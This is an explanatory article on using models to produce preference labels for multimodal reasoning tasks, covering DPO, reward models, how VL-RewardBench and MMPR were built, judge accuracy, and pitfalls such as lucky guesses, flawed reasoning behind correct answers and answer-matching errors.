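# AI-assisted preference labelling for hard multimodal reasoning tasks without human preference labels

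## Preference labels and why hard reasoning about images has few of them

A preference label records which of two responses to the same question is better. Developers use these labels to train AI models towards the responses people would choose, and to test whether an automatic grader can tell good responses from bad ones. Labels are fairly plentiful for text-only questions but scarce for questions that combine an image with several steps of reasoning, such as a geometry problem with a diagram or a chemistry question about a drawn molecule. Sets of such questions usually include little beyond the correct final answers. In AI-assisted preference labelling, models produce the missing labels, and people sometimes check the results.

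The basic record is the preference pair, which consists of a question with its image and two responses, the better one marked "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Suppose a diagram shows a triangle ABC whose side BC continues past C to a point D. The diagram gives 40° for the angle at A and 110° for the exterior angle ACD, and the question asks for the angle at B. One response uses the rule that an exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles, subtracts 40 from 110 and answers 70°. The other takes 110° to be the interior angle at C, subtracts 40 and 110 from 180 and answers 30°. The 70° solution is the chosen response. The 30° solution reads smoothly and its arithmetic is correct, so someone who saw only the text could not tell that it assigns the 110° to the wrong angle.

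### Training on pairs and testing judges

One way to train on such pairs is to build a reward model, a model that learns from them to score responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, started from a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text as input and writes text), removed the part that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with preferences, they and most others in the field rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that response A beats response B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B), through the logistic function σ:

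P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the reward model scores the 70° solution 2.0 and the 30° solution 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that the 70° solution is preferred is about 82%. Training lowers a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label, and here the penalty is 0.20. If an annotator had marked the 30° solution as better by mistake, the same scores would give that label a probability of only 18% and a penalty of 1.70, and training would raise the score of the misreading. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, so the formula doesn't measure whether either solution is good, and both solutions in a pair can be wrong.

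A finished reward model can supply the signal for further training. It can also help select answers at inference time through Best-of-N, in which the system samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a language model's own probabilities can play the part of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. For one preference pair the quantity to minimise is

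loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a whole response, given the question and image, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. At first the two models are identical, so both ratios equal one, the expression inside σ is zero, and each response has an even chance of being preferred. Each training step then makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method only on text, in summarisation, dialogue and sentiment control. Developers of vision-language models have since widely adopted it.

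Both formulas take the order of each pair as given and have no way to check it, so the source of that order, whether a chemist, a crowdworker or another model, determines what the trained model learns.

Researchers also use preference pairs to test judges, which are models that score a response or say which of two is better. The tester hides the label, shows the judge the question, the image and both responses, and counts how often its verdict matches the label. Random guessing would match half the time. Reward models that output only a number can be tested the same way, but many recent ones write an assessment of both responses and then name the better one. *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train this second kind by reinforcement learning, which also requires labels because the judge earns a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the recorded preference and 0 when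 it does not.

### What the question sets record

Two question sets recur in work on visual reasoning. One is derived from *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), a larger collection of 11,550 college-level questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, with images ranging from music sheets to chemical structures. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice. Only 2,035 of all the questions (17.62%) come with an explanation of the answer.

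Some of these questions could be answered without the image, so Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made a harder version, *MMMU-Pro*. They ran four text-only language models on each question ten times and removed every question that at least three of the models answered correctly in most attempts. They drew 1,800 questions from the rest, increased the answer options from four to as many as ten, and removed another 70 questions whose connection to the image was weak or unclear. Each of the remaining 1,730 questions also has a version in which the question appears inside a screenshot or photograph, for a total of 3,460.

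The other set, *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), has 2,612 mathematics problems with diagrams, at roughly high-school level. Of these, 1,746 are in plane geometry and the rest are in solid geometry and functions. Annotators turned each problem into six versions that divide the information differently between text and diagram, making 15,672 test items. The versions range from text that states everything, with no diagram, to a picture that contains the whole question.

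Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) needed preference pairs from both sets for *VL-RewardBench*, a benchmark for judges, but found that the originals offered only correct answers. This is slightly too strong for MathVerse, where 1,236 problems (47.3%) have a detailed explanation. An explanation gives one good solution, which can help a grader follow the problem but doesn't show which of two other solutions is better when both depart from it.

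### Why people have labelled so little of this material

Human labelling of responses about images first focused on hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support, rather than on hard reasoning. In an early effort, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers for $3,000. Workers chose the response with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. One of the paper's sample questions is about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, and anyone can see at a glance that the motorcycle in the picture is parked with nobody on it.

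Much of the later work followed this pattern. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, a survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tabulates public preference datasets by topic and by who or what labelled them. Four of the datasets have human labels, and three of those cover only hallucination. The table names no human annotators for any dataset devoted to mathematics or reasoning.

The fourth human-labelled set, *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is much broader. More than 50 annotators produced over 120,000 pairs from about 30,000 queries on images, video and safety. Only 2,125 of the queries are in the multiple-choice class, which includes reading text from images and recognising icons as well as mathematics. Some of the longer queries may also be reasoning questions, so this figure is a rough guide to how little the set covers reasoning.

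One obstacle is that annotators need subject knowledge. Yue and colleagues tested 90 college seniors on MMMU, three for each subject, giving them questions from their own field and letting them consult their textbooks. Their results ranged from 76.2% to 88.6%. The students were solving problems, and comparing two solutions may be easier when one contains an obvious mistake. Still, someone who would get one question in six wrong with a textbook open is an unreliable judge of two confidently written solutions, and a crowdworker from outside the field would be less reliable still.

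The best models now score above the estimated range for human experts on MMMU-Pro. From the earlier results, Yue and colleagues estimated that human experts would score between 73.0% and 85.4% on the ten-option version, where the best model of 2024 reached 55.0%. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) leaderboard listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.64% on September 1, 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 89%. The margin is uncertain because the human figures are estimates and the test conditions differ. But a student expert without the answer key would now often be comparing solutions by a model that is better at solving the problems.

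Labelling long solutions also takes time, because an error can occur at any line and a careful reader has to check every line against the figure. In MM-RLHF, annotators spent more than eight minutes on average on each query in the long-answer image class.

Some suitable labels exist but are not public. Wang and colleagues at Skywork had annotators assess the correctness and reasoning of model solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, which gave about 50,000 comparisons that the company keeps proprietary. Public sets are still small. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduced an image benchmark in which people ranked eight responses to each of 240 prompts, 80 of which are visual reasoning prompts. Each ranking contains 28 pairs, so these 80 prompts yield 2,240 comparisons, but they cover only 80 problems.

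Preference labels are much more plentiful for text. *MSRL* used about a million labelled text examples to make up for the lack of image data when training its judge. The judge learned to compare responses on text first, then on image captions, and finally on a limited number of real image pairs. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 66.6% to 75.9% with no new multimodal labels. This is good evidence that skill in judging carries over from text to images, although the last stage still needed image pairs.

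### When an answer key is enough

How much work is left for a model depends on the question. If there is an answer key and exactly one of the two responses matches it, that response is preferred. When the key says 70°, a response that answers 70° ranks above one that answers 30°, and no one has to read the working. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, built most of their MMPR dataset from questions of this type.

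Many worthwhile questions have no answer key. There are many acceptable ways to explain how the machine in a photograph works, or what a chart implies for next year's budget, so a response can't be checked by matching it to a short string. Either someone has to judge the two responses, or the developer has to produce them in a way that shows which is better.

The harder case is a question whose answer key is not enough to judge the response. A third solution to the triangle problem might assume that AB and AC are equal because they look equal, split the remaining 140° into two angles of 70°, and give the correct answer. The two sides are equal, but the response had no grounds for saying so, and the same habit will fail on diagrams where sides only look equal. The key cannot distinguish this solution from the sound one. If it becomes the chosen response in a pair, DPO makes the entire text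 more likely, including the unsupported guess. Luck can also produce a correct answer without sound reasoning, since random choice scores 12.8% on the ten-option questions of MMMU-Pro. *MathVerse* (Zhang et al.) shows the corresponding problem with failures, using three model solutions that all end in a wrong answer after intermediate reasoning of quite different quality.

As models improve, an answer key more often fails to show which of two responses is better. If a model is right 55% of the time, two responses sampled independently from it will differ in correctness on at most about half of the questions. At 89% accuracy, the maximum falls to about a fifth (2 × 0.89 × 0.11). On the remaining questions, both responses are right or both are wrong, so the key can't be used to rank them.

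Developers have four main ways to obtain labels without starting from human preferences. They can have a judge draft a label for each pair and ask people to confirm, correct or discard it. They can compare final answers with a key, but *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) notes that this leaves the intermediate reasoning unchecked. They can deliberately make one response worse, for instance by inserting an error, but according to *DT2IT-MRM* reward models then tend to learn the traces of the editing. Or they can have a stronger model grade both responses, which risks position bias (favouring a response because it comes first or second) and poor labels where the grader has no reference answer.

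## Drafting labels with a model and checking them by hand

Checking a proposed label should be faster than labelling from scratch, because the checker has a verdict and its reasons as well as the two solutions. Li and colleagues used this method for the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main vision-language model in 2024, drafted a label for each pair of solutions, and the researchers confirmed, changed or discarded it. They started with 3,114 questions that had answer keys but no preference labels, and finished with 318 preference pairs.

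### Building the reasoning pairs

The 1,568 single-image questions in MMMU-Pro made up about half of the question set. The other 1,546 questions came from two versions of MathVerse, chosen because a solver has to rely heavily on the diagram. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the candidate responses, since commercial models were then clearly better at these questions than open ones.

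Li and colleagues paired two responses only when their lengths were close. With l₁ and l₂ as the word counts, the condition was

|l₁ − l₂| / min(l₁, l₂) < 0.1

In the triangle problem, if the exterior-angle solution has 60 words and the misreading has 64, they differ by 4/60, or 6.7%, and can form a pair. If the solution that guesses at equal sides has 48 words, it differs from the exterior-angle solution by 12/48, or 25%, so they cannot be paired under the rule.

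The rule guards against verbosity bias, a judge's tendency to favour the longer response. If the better response were usually longer, a judge could score well by always picking the longer one. But the rule also excludes pairs whose responses differ in length because they differ in quality, as with the short guess and the full derivation. The rule left 1,204 pairs. If each of the three models wrote one response per question, there were 9,342 possible pairs, and the rule removed about 87% of them.

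GPT-4o then compared the two responses in each pair. The prompt, printed in the appendix to the paper's first version, includes the correct answer from the key. It also includes instructions to assess accuracy, completeness, clarity and relevance, explain the reasoning with reference to the image and the correct answer, and finish with an overall verdict. The two responses appear in random order, which spreads any position bias evenly over the set, but the bias can still make an individual draft label wrong.

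Because GPT-4o had the key, its own judgement mattered mainly when both responses reached the correct answer and the difference lay in the working.

Three authors reviewed the drafts. They discarded a pair if both answers were wrong according to the answer key, and kept it if at least one was right or partly right. They preferred a right answer to a wrong one and, when both were right, the response with more complete and logical reasoning. Two other authors then rechecked the labels, and the group settled disagreements by discussion.

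Under these rules, the exterior-angle solution is preferred to the 30° misreading regardless of what GPT-4o wrote about them. Two responses that both answer 30° are discarded. If the lucky guess had been 57 words long, it would have passed the length rule. The reviewers would then have had to spot the unsupported guess themselves, because it gives the same answer as the sound solution, 70°.

For such cases, the annotation guidelines allow reviewers to "refer to the judge result of GPT-4o", and the review screen shows GPT-4o's full assessment beside the responses. The human check is therefore least independent on the pairs that the answer key can't settle, where GPT-4o's assessment matters most. If GPT-4o missed the unsupported guess and called the solution clear and complete, a hurried reviewer could easily agree.

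A screenshot of the review screen in the appendix shows how close these decisions can be. The question is which geopolitical model a map presents, and both responses correctly choose Mackinder's Heartland-Rimland model. One identifies the two regions by the solid and dashed lines on the map. The other doesn't mention the lines, but adds that the Heartland is central Eurasia and has strategic importance. GPT-4o preferred this response for its greater detail, although it is one word shorter (38 words against 39) and less closely tied to the image. A reviewer could reasonably reverse that verdict or mark the pair as differing only in style. The screen also attributes one of the responses to Qwen-VL-Max, an Alibaba model that is not among the three named writers, so either the screenshot comes from a trial run or the paper's list of writers is incomplete.

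### What the low yield means

The 318 remaining pairs are about 26% of the 1,204. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues give the yield as 318 out of 3,114 source questions, or about 10%. Losing this many pairs is tolerable for a benchmark, since a few hundred clean pairs are enough to tell good judges from bad ones. But a developer who wanted 50,000 training pairs would need to draft and review about 190,000 at the same 26% yield.

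The first version of the paper doesn't break down the 886 lost pairs by reason. It also doesn't report how many drafts the reviewers reversed, so readers can't calculate the error rate of GPT-4o's draft labels. Also missing is the number of the 318 labels that follow directly from the key, as opposed to those that depend on comparing the reasoning.

Reviewers could also set a pair aside if they lacked the relevant knowledge, and the guidelines give medical images as an example. The reviewers were computer scientists, so the remaining pairs probably lean towards questions that computer scientists can check. High-quality labels on those pairs are therefore weak evidence of label quality on questions that need a specialist.

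People can also correct the solution instead of the label. For *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), GPT-4o drafted reasoning steps for multi-image questions, and human experts corrected them. Each faulty draft became a rejected response and its corrected version the chosen one, which gave 2,313 samples. Experts have to find a mistake to fix it, which takes closer reading than clicking "first better". But the corrections may leave traces of editing, just as deliberately inserted errors do.

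### Selecting hard pairs with small models

The other 932 pairs in VL-RewardBench already had preference labels. Li and colleagues used models to find difficult pairs in five public datasets, which together held about 100,000 pairs according to their slides. People had chosen the better response in WildVision and RLHF-V, models had judged the responses in VLFeedback and RLAIF-V, and POVID was made by adding errors to good image descriptions. Most of the pairs test whether a response describes an image truthfully. For example, one pair contains a response describing five cows eating grass and an altered copy with six.

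Four small models filtered the pairs: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. Each model judged every pair three times, with the responses in random order, and its majority verdict counted. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if all four majority verdicts contradicted the label, which left 3,785 pairs.

The benchmark uses pairs that several small models all fail on, in the expectation that larger models will find the same things hard. Collecting the failures of the best model available would have made the benchmark reflect that model's quirks and go out of date with it. A control experiment supports the expectation. On random pairs from the same datasets, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the label about 95% of the time. On the filtered pairs, its accuracy, averaged over the general and hallucination categories, was 61.6%. If its mistakes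 had been unrelated to those of the small models, its accuracy would have stayed near 95%.

The filter also concentrates wrong labels, because a competent judge contradicts a label that is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels in the original pool are reversed and each small model independently picks the better response two times in three, roughly Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the random pairs. All four models would contradict a correct label with probability (1/3)⁴, or 1.2%, and a reversed label with probability (2/3)⁴, or 19.8%. Out of 100,000 pairs, about 1,170 correctly labelled and 990 mislabelled ones would pass the filter, so 46% of the selected labels would be wrong. Real models make correlated mistakes, so these numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who selects pairs because models disagree with their labels should expect many of those labels to be wrong.

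The drafted labels therefore needed human checking. Three authors removed pairs that had a reversed label, two incorrect responses, only stylistic differences or a poor image, or that required expert knowledge. Two more authors reviewed the rest. This left 932 of the 3,785 candidate pairs, or 25%. At about 65 seconds a pair, one pass over all the candidates would take around 68 hours. The reviewers also recorded what the rejected response got wrong. In 531 of the 895 tagged pairs, it mentioned objects absent from the image or overlooked objects that were present, and in 184 it misrecognised text, places, positions or faces.

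### How judges scored in 2024

Li and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models as judges. Each model judged every pair of responses five times, with the responses in random order, and the majority verdict counted. The judges did not see the answer key. The table shows the accuracy of seven of them, in percent.

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
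| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 | 55.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 | 28.3 |

GPT-4o scored highest on the 318 reasoning pairs, at 70.5%, and the other 15 models scored between 51.1% and 64.2%. With so few pairs, a judge guessing at random could score as high as 55% by luck, and two of the 16 models scored below that. GPT-4o's lead deserves some caution because it also wrote some of the responses and drafted the labels. It had the correct answer when it drafted the labels but not when it was tested, so its score doesn't mean that 29.5% of its draft labels were wrong.

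The paper gives GPT-4o's overall accuracy as 65.4% in the conference record's abstract but 65.8% in the results table, a difference of about five pairs. The table also gives 62.4%, the plain average of GPT-4o's accuracy in the three categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro is ahead of GPT-4o over all pairs because 60% of them are hallucination pairs, but the two models are practically level (62.5% and 62.4%) when each category counts equally.

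Specialised judges have since scored higher. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) reported 75.2% over all pairs for a seven-billion-parameter reward model in *Rationale Matters*, close to the 75.9% of *MSRL*. Their training data included pairs from RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, which also supplied pairs to VL-RewardBench, so part of the improvement could come from material the model had already seen, unless they removed the overlap.

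Having a judge vote several times had mixed effects. When Li and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to seven, GPT-4o's average over the three categories rose from 60.3% to 62.7%, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. Increasing it from one to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's score by 1.7 points and that of Molmo-72B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by 2.6. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that methods which help language models on text may not carry over to visual judging.

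Majority voting itself explains much of the pattern. If a judge has a 60% chance of being right on each vote and the votes are independent, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time. More votes make the majority more likely to match the judge's usual verdict, whether right or wrong, and the filter had selected pairs that weak judges usually get wrong. The changes are small because votes from the same model are far from independent. They are also no larger than the effect of the sampling settings, which moved GPT-4o-mini's average between 43.2% and 47.8%.

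Training a model to judge helped more. LLaVA-Critic, a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained on evaluation examples, gained 14.7 points when it scored responses one at a time and 9.2 points when it compared them. Little of this gain seems to have come from the reasoning pairs, where the version that compares responses reached 60.0%, against 57.1% for the original model in the main results.

### Whether the scores predict better selection

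To test whether VL-RewardBench scores predict how well a judge does in practice, Li and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B each write eight responses to every MMMU-Pro question. Six judges then each picked the best response by comparing them in pairs. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores brought larger gains from this Best-of-N selection, with a correlation of 0.946 for Qwen2-VL-7B's responses and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision's. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

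Six judges are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval around 0.914 runs from about 0.40 to 0.99. The result also has a simple alternative explanation. The best model of 2024 scored about 55% on MMMU-Pro itself, so a strong judge could approach 52.5% by solving the question and choosing a response with the same answer. That ability is useful where answers are short, but it doesn't require the judge to assess the reasoning steps.

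The relationship also fails for at least one other kind of judge. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without human preference labels. They kept a vision-language model fixed and trained a small scoring layer on its internal activations to rate a web caption above a copy with an altered detail, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. The version built on an eight-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on VL-RewardBench, and the two-billion-parameter version scored 66.9%. Yet on a set of hard questions where the model writing the responses was often confidently wrong, the smaller version selected correct answers 3.6 points more often than the larger one.

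They then retrained the scoring layer on a model's own correct and incorrect outputs, as sorted by an automatic checker. The scorer's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5%, but it became better at selecting captions. The share of selected captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 points lower than with the model's default output. On the reasoning benchmarks MathVista and MMMU, however, a majority vote over the candidates' final answers beat the caption-trained scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A developer choosing a judge for Best-of-N should therefore test it on responses from the model whose outputs it will rank, and compare it with a majority vote.

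### Do judges fail more at perception than at reasoning?

The best-known finding from VL-RewardBench is that judges make more errors on visual perception than on reasoning. Li and colleagues reported error rates above 67% on pairs that test whether an object is present or what it is, against an average of 41.8% on the reasoning pairs. On the project page, *VLRewardBench* (2025), they recommend improving visual perception first.

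One pair in the paper shows this kind of failure. The question is how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. One response correctly says three of each, and the other says two sinks and four mirrors and describes the taps and hand dryers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the incorrect response and called it more accurate and informative.

Such failures are real, but the error rates don't support the comparison. Every perception pair is in the benchmark because four small models misjudged it, while the reasoning pairs weren't filtered this way. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four, so its 80.9% error rate on recognition pairs comes mostly from selecting pairs it had already got wrong.

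The random pairs from the control experiment better show how judges perform without this selection. The table compares judges' accuracy on these pairs, on the filtered general and hallucination pairs, and on the reasoning pairs. The random sample has the same mix of source datasets as the filtered one.

| Judge | Random pairs | Filtered pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.2 | 61.6 | 64.2 |
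| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 96.0 | 53.7 | 58.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.3 | 38.3 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6 | 26.2 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.5 | 25.3 | 51.1 |
| Molmo-7B | 62.8 | 31.5 | 56.2 |

All six judges did worse on the filtered pairs than on the reasoning pairs, as the paper's claim would predict. Without the filter, all six did worse on the reasoning pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, was wrong on about 5% of the random pairs and 36% of the reasoning pairs.

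This doesn't establish that reasoning is harder to judge, because the groups differ in other ways. Each reasoning pair contains two responses of similar length from strong models, whereas the random pairs include altered descriptions whose errors may be easy to spot. A fair test would use responses of comparable quality in both groups and select the pairs by the same rule.

The paper's finding about model size has a similar problem. Going from the 7B to the 72B version of Qwen2-VL cut errors on counting pairs from 74.1% to 55.9%, while larger models reduced reasoning errors by only 6.0 points on average. Li and colleagues inferred that scale helps perception more than reasoning. But the counting pairs were selected based on the 7B model's errors and not the 72B model's, so the 72B model would have looked better on them even if the two were equally able.

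Other results count against the claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72.5% even on the filtered hallucination pairs, compared with 64.2% on reasoning. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) built Multimodal RewardBench, a set of 5,211 expert-annotated comparisons, and found that most judges struggled with reasoning and safety. According to figures collected by Li, Fan and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on 86% to 87% of that benchmark's pairs about visual questions, but on only 68% to 69% in mathematics and 56% to 65% in coding.

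The categories are also hard to separate. Li and colleagues recorded the type of error for the general and hallucination pairs, but counted every wrong verdict on a reasoning pair as a reasoning failure. If a judge prefers the 30° solution because it mistakes the 110° in the triangle for the interior angle, it has misread the diagram, but the error would count as a reasoning failure. To find out how much of the 41.8% comes from such misreadings, someone would have to check where the judge went wrong on each misjudged pair.

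## Labels derived from an answer key

VL-RewardBench used the answer key to label every pair in which only one response was correct, regardless of GPT-4o's draft label. Wang and colleagues built most of their MMPR dataset from such pairs, without a judge or reviewer. This makes it practical to produce millions of labels, but each label depends only on a solution's final answer.

### From a key to 2.5 million pairs

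The developer has a model write several solutions to one question, each with its reasoning followed by a line that begins "Final answer". A script extracts the answer from that line, compares it with the key, and sorts the solutions into matching and non-matching groups. It then takes one solution from each group and marks the matching one as chosen.

For MMPR, models from the open InternVL2 series wrote up to 32 solutions to each question, and the script formed at most 15 pairs from them. If 20 of 32 solutions to the triangle problem give 70° and the other 12 don't, there are 240 ways to pair a matching solution with a non-matching one, and 15 of those pairs go into the dataset. A solution with no clear final answer goes in the non-matching group even if its reasoning is sound.

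This gave about 2.5 million pairs on science, charts, mathematics and text in images. Another 750,000 pairs in MMPR don't use a key. The chosen responses average 300 tokens and the rejected ones about 350. The longest rejected response has 4,097 tokens, twice as many as the longest chosen one, probably because the non-matching group includes rambling solutions that never reach an answer. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to favour shorter responses, the reverse of the usual verbosity bias.

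Wang and colleagues excluded general questions about photographs and questions about scanned documents from this part of MMPR. The answer keys for such questions are often one word or a short phrase, so a correct answer given as a synonym or a full sentence fails the match.

### What training on the pairs achieved

Wang and colleagues trained InternVL2-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on both parts of MMPR. Its best score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, rose from 58.3 to 67.0, about level with the 67.5 of InternVL2-76B, which did not have this training. Writing out its reasoning before answering lowered the original model's score from 58.3 to 56.8, but raised the trained model's score from 64.5 to 67.0.

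The rejected responses account for only part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the chosen responses alone, it scored 64.2 on MathVista, 2.8 points below the model trained on both chosen and rejected responses. That is 28 questions on the usual 1,000-question subset, and chance could explain much of the difference. The rejected responses made a much larger difference on M3CoT, a set of multi-step science and mathematics questions, where fine-tuning scored 67.8 and preference training 79.2. But M3CoT is also one of MMPR's sources, so the model had trained on similar questions.

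When Wang and colleagues trained a model on these long solutions with DPO alone, 16.4% of its responses were gibberish or endless repetition with no readable answer. They therefore used a method they call mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which combines DPO with a term that rates each response separately and a term that makes the model imitate the chosen response. With MPO, the share of unreadable responses fell to 0.3%.

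In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues also drew more pairs from the same 7,861 M3CoT training questions. Accuracy rose steadily as they increased the number of pairs from 10,000 to 100,000, or about 13 per question.

These scores are now out of date. *Genesis* (2026) lists MathVista scores of 71.6 for InternVL3-8B, 74.3 for the open model Qwen3-VL-4B and 81.3 for GPT-5. MPO remained in use for at least one more generation of models, since *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists it as part of the InternVL2.5 series.

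Other recent systems use the key as a reward instead of using it to make pairs. *Genesis* uses a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training favours those with a reward above the group's average. Like a pair from the key, a reward that depends only on the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. The model also learns nothing from it when every response in the group is right or every one is wrong, because none is then above average. *Genesis* adds a judge's scores for the logic, completeness and consistency of the steps, so two responses with the same answer can earn different rewards, though the final answer keeps the largest weight.

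### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Multimodal RewardBench provides the best measure of how often a right answer comes with flawed reasoning. For questions from MMMU-Pro and MathVista, Yasunaga and colleagues sampled ten responses from one model and picked one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answer and found flaws in about 40% of cases. The team removed those pairs.

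If the same rate held for MMPR, about a million of its chosen responses would contain flawed reasoning. The actual number could be lower because many MMPR questions only require reading a chart or a sign. It could also be higher because the InternVL2 models were weaker than some of the models Yasunaga and colleagues sampled.

A pair can be in the right order and still teach bad reasoning. Take the solution that guesses at equal sides and answers 70°, and pair it with the misreading that answers 30°. Neither is sound, but the first at least gives the correct angle, so a judge that prefers it has made a defensible choice. Training on the pair still reinforces the guess, because DPO works on the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens:

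log π(response) = Σₜ log π(tokenₜ | question, image, earlier tokens)

This sum treats the line "AB and AC look equal" the same way as the correct division that follows it. If both responses open with exactly the same words, the terms for those words cancel in the DPO loss, but the terms for a flaw that appears only in the chosen response remain. MPO's imitation term contains no rejected response, so it reinforces even a mistake that both responses share.

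Conversely, a rejected solution may have nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, and DPO makes all ten less likely.

### Lucky guesses and questions without a pair

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of multiple-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. With four options per question, it gets another 15% of the set right by luck, so 27% of its right answers are lucky guesses. With ten options, it gets only another 6% right by luck, which is 13% of its right answers.

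The share of lucky guesses can be much higher among chosen responses, because a question produces a pair only when some samples are right and others are wrong. If the model solves the same 40% of questions on every attempt, those questions produce no pairs, and every chosen response is a lucky guess. If the model has a 40% chance of solving any question on each attempt, the 27% still applies. Real models fall between these extremes.

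Questions without a pair are common when samples are few. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that n independent samples give no pair is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

A question yields no preference pair when its sampled solutions are all correct or all wrong. For a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, the chance of this is 35% with ten samples and 3% with 32. Yasunaga and colleagues used ten samples and discarded 20% of their questions for this reason. The discarded questions are the easiest and the hardest for the model that wrote the solutions, so a stronger model loses a different set.

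Drawing more samples recovers some of these questions, but on the hardest ones the matches are mostly lucky guesses. *DatBench* (2026), a clean-up of 33 visual test sets by the company DatologyAI, gives the chance that at least one of M random guesses hits the right option out of N as 1 − (1 − 1/N)^M. With 32 guesses, this is 99.99% for four options and 97% for ten. A four-option question that the model can only guess at will therefore almost always give a pair. On average, eight of the 32 solutions match the key and 24 don't, which is more than enough to fill MMPR's limit of 15 pairs. The question then counts as much in training as one that the model sometimes solves properly.

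A developer could limit this by using only questions where the share of samples matching the key is clearly above 1/N. Open-ended numerical questions are less affected because a random number is rarely the right answer.

### When the match is wrong

The script can also reject a correct solution because of how the answer is formatted. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab describe a grader that accepts "4" but marks "$4.00" wrong. Sometimes the key itself is inconsistent. *Enhancing Scientific Visual Question Answering through Multimodal Reasoning and Ensemble Modeling* (2025) reports that, in a set of questions on scientific figures, some keys used "three" and others "3".

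Such cases can make up a large part of the rejected group. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) used a language model to recheck answers that the official scoring had marked wrong. The model accepted 28–48% of them on ST-VQA and 21–32% on TextVQA, two datasets of questions about text in photographs. On machine-written questions about charts, it accepted at most 4%.

Wang and colleagues were right to keep charts in MMPR and to leave out document questions, where the recheck accepted 19–46% of the answers marked wrong. But they also kept ST-VQA and TextVQA. The recheck's percentages are not error rates for MMPR, because MMPR's matching rule may differ from the official scoring and the recheck relied on a model that was given only text. They do suggest that many pairs from ST-VQA and TextVQA contrast two acceptable answers and teach the model only which wording matches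 the answer key.

Answer-extraction failures affect some models more than others. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions. The script could read every answer from the two open models but failed on 10% of those from GPT-5-nano, which often answered in free prose. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025) describes a similar problem with the long outputs of recent reasoning models. If a developer pairs solutions from different models, the wordier model's solutions will be labelled as rejected more often, and a reward model may learn to give its style lower scores. MMPR largely avoids this because all its solutions come from one family of models.

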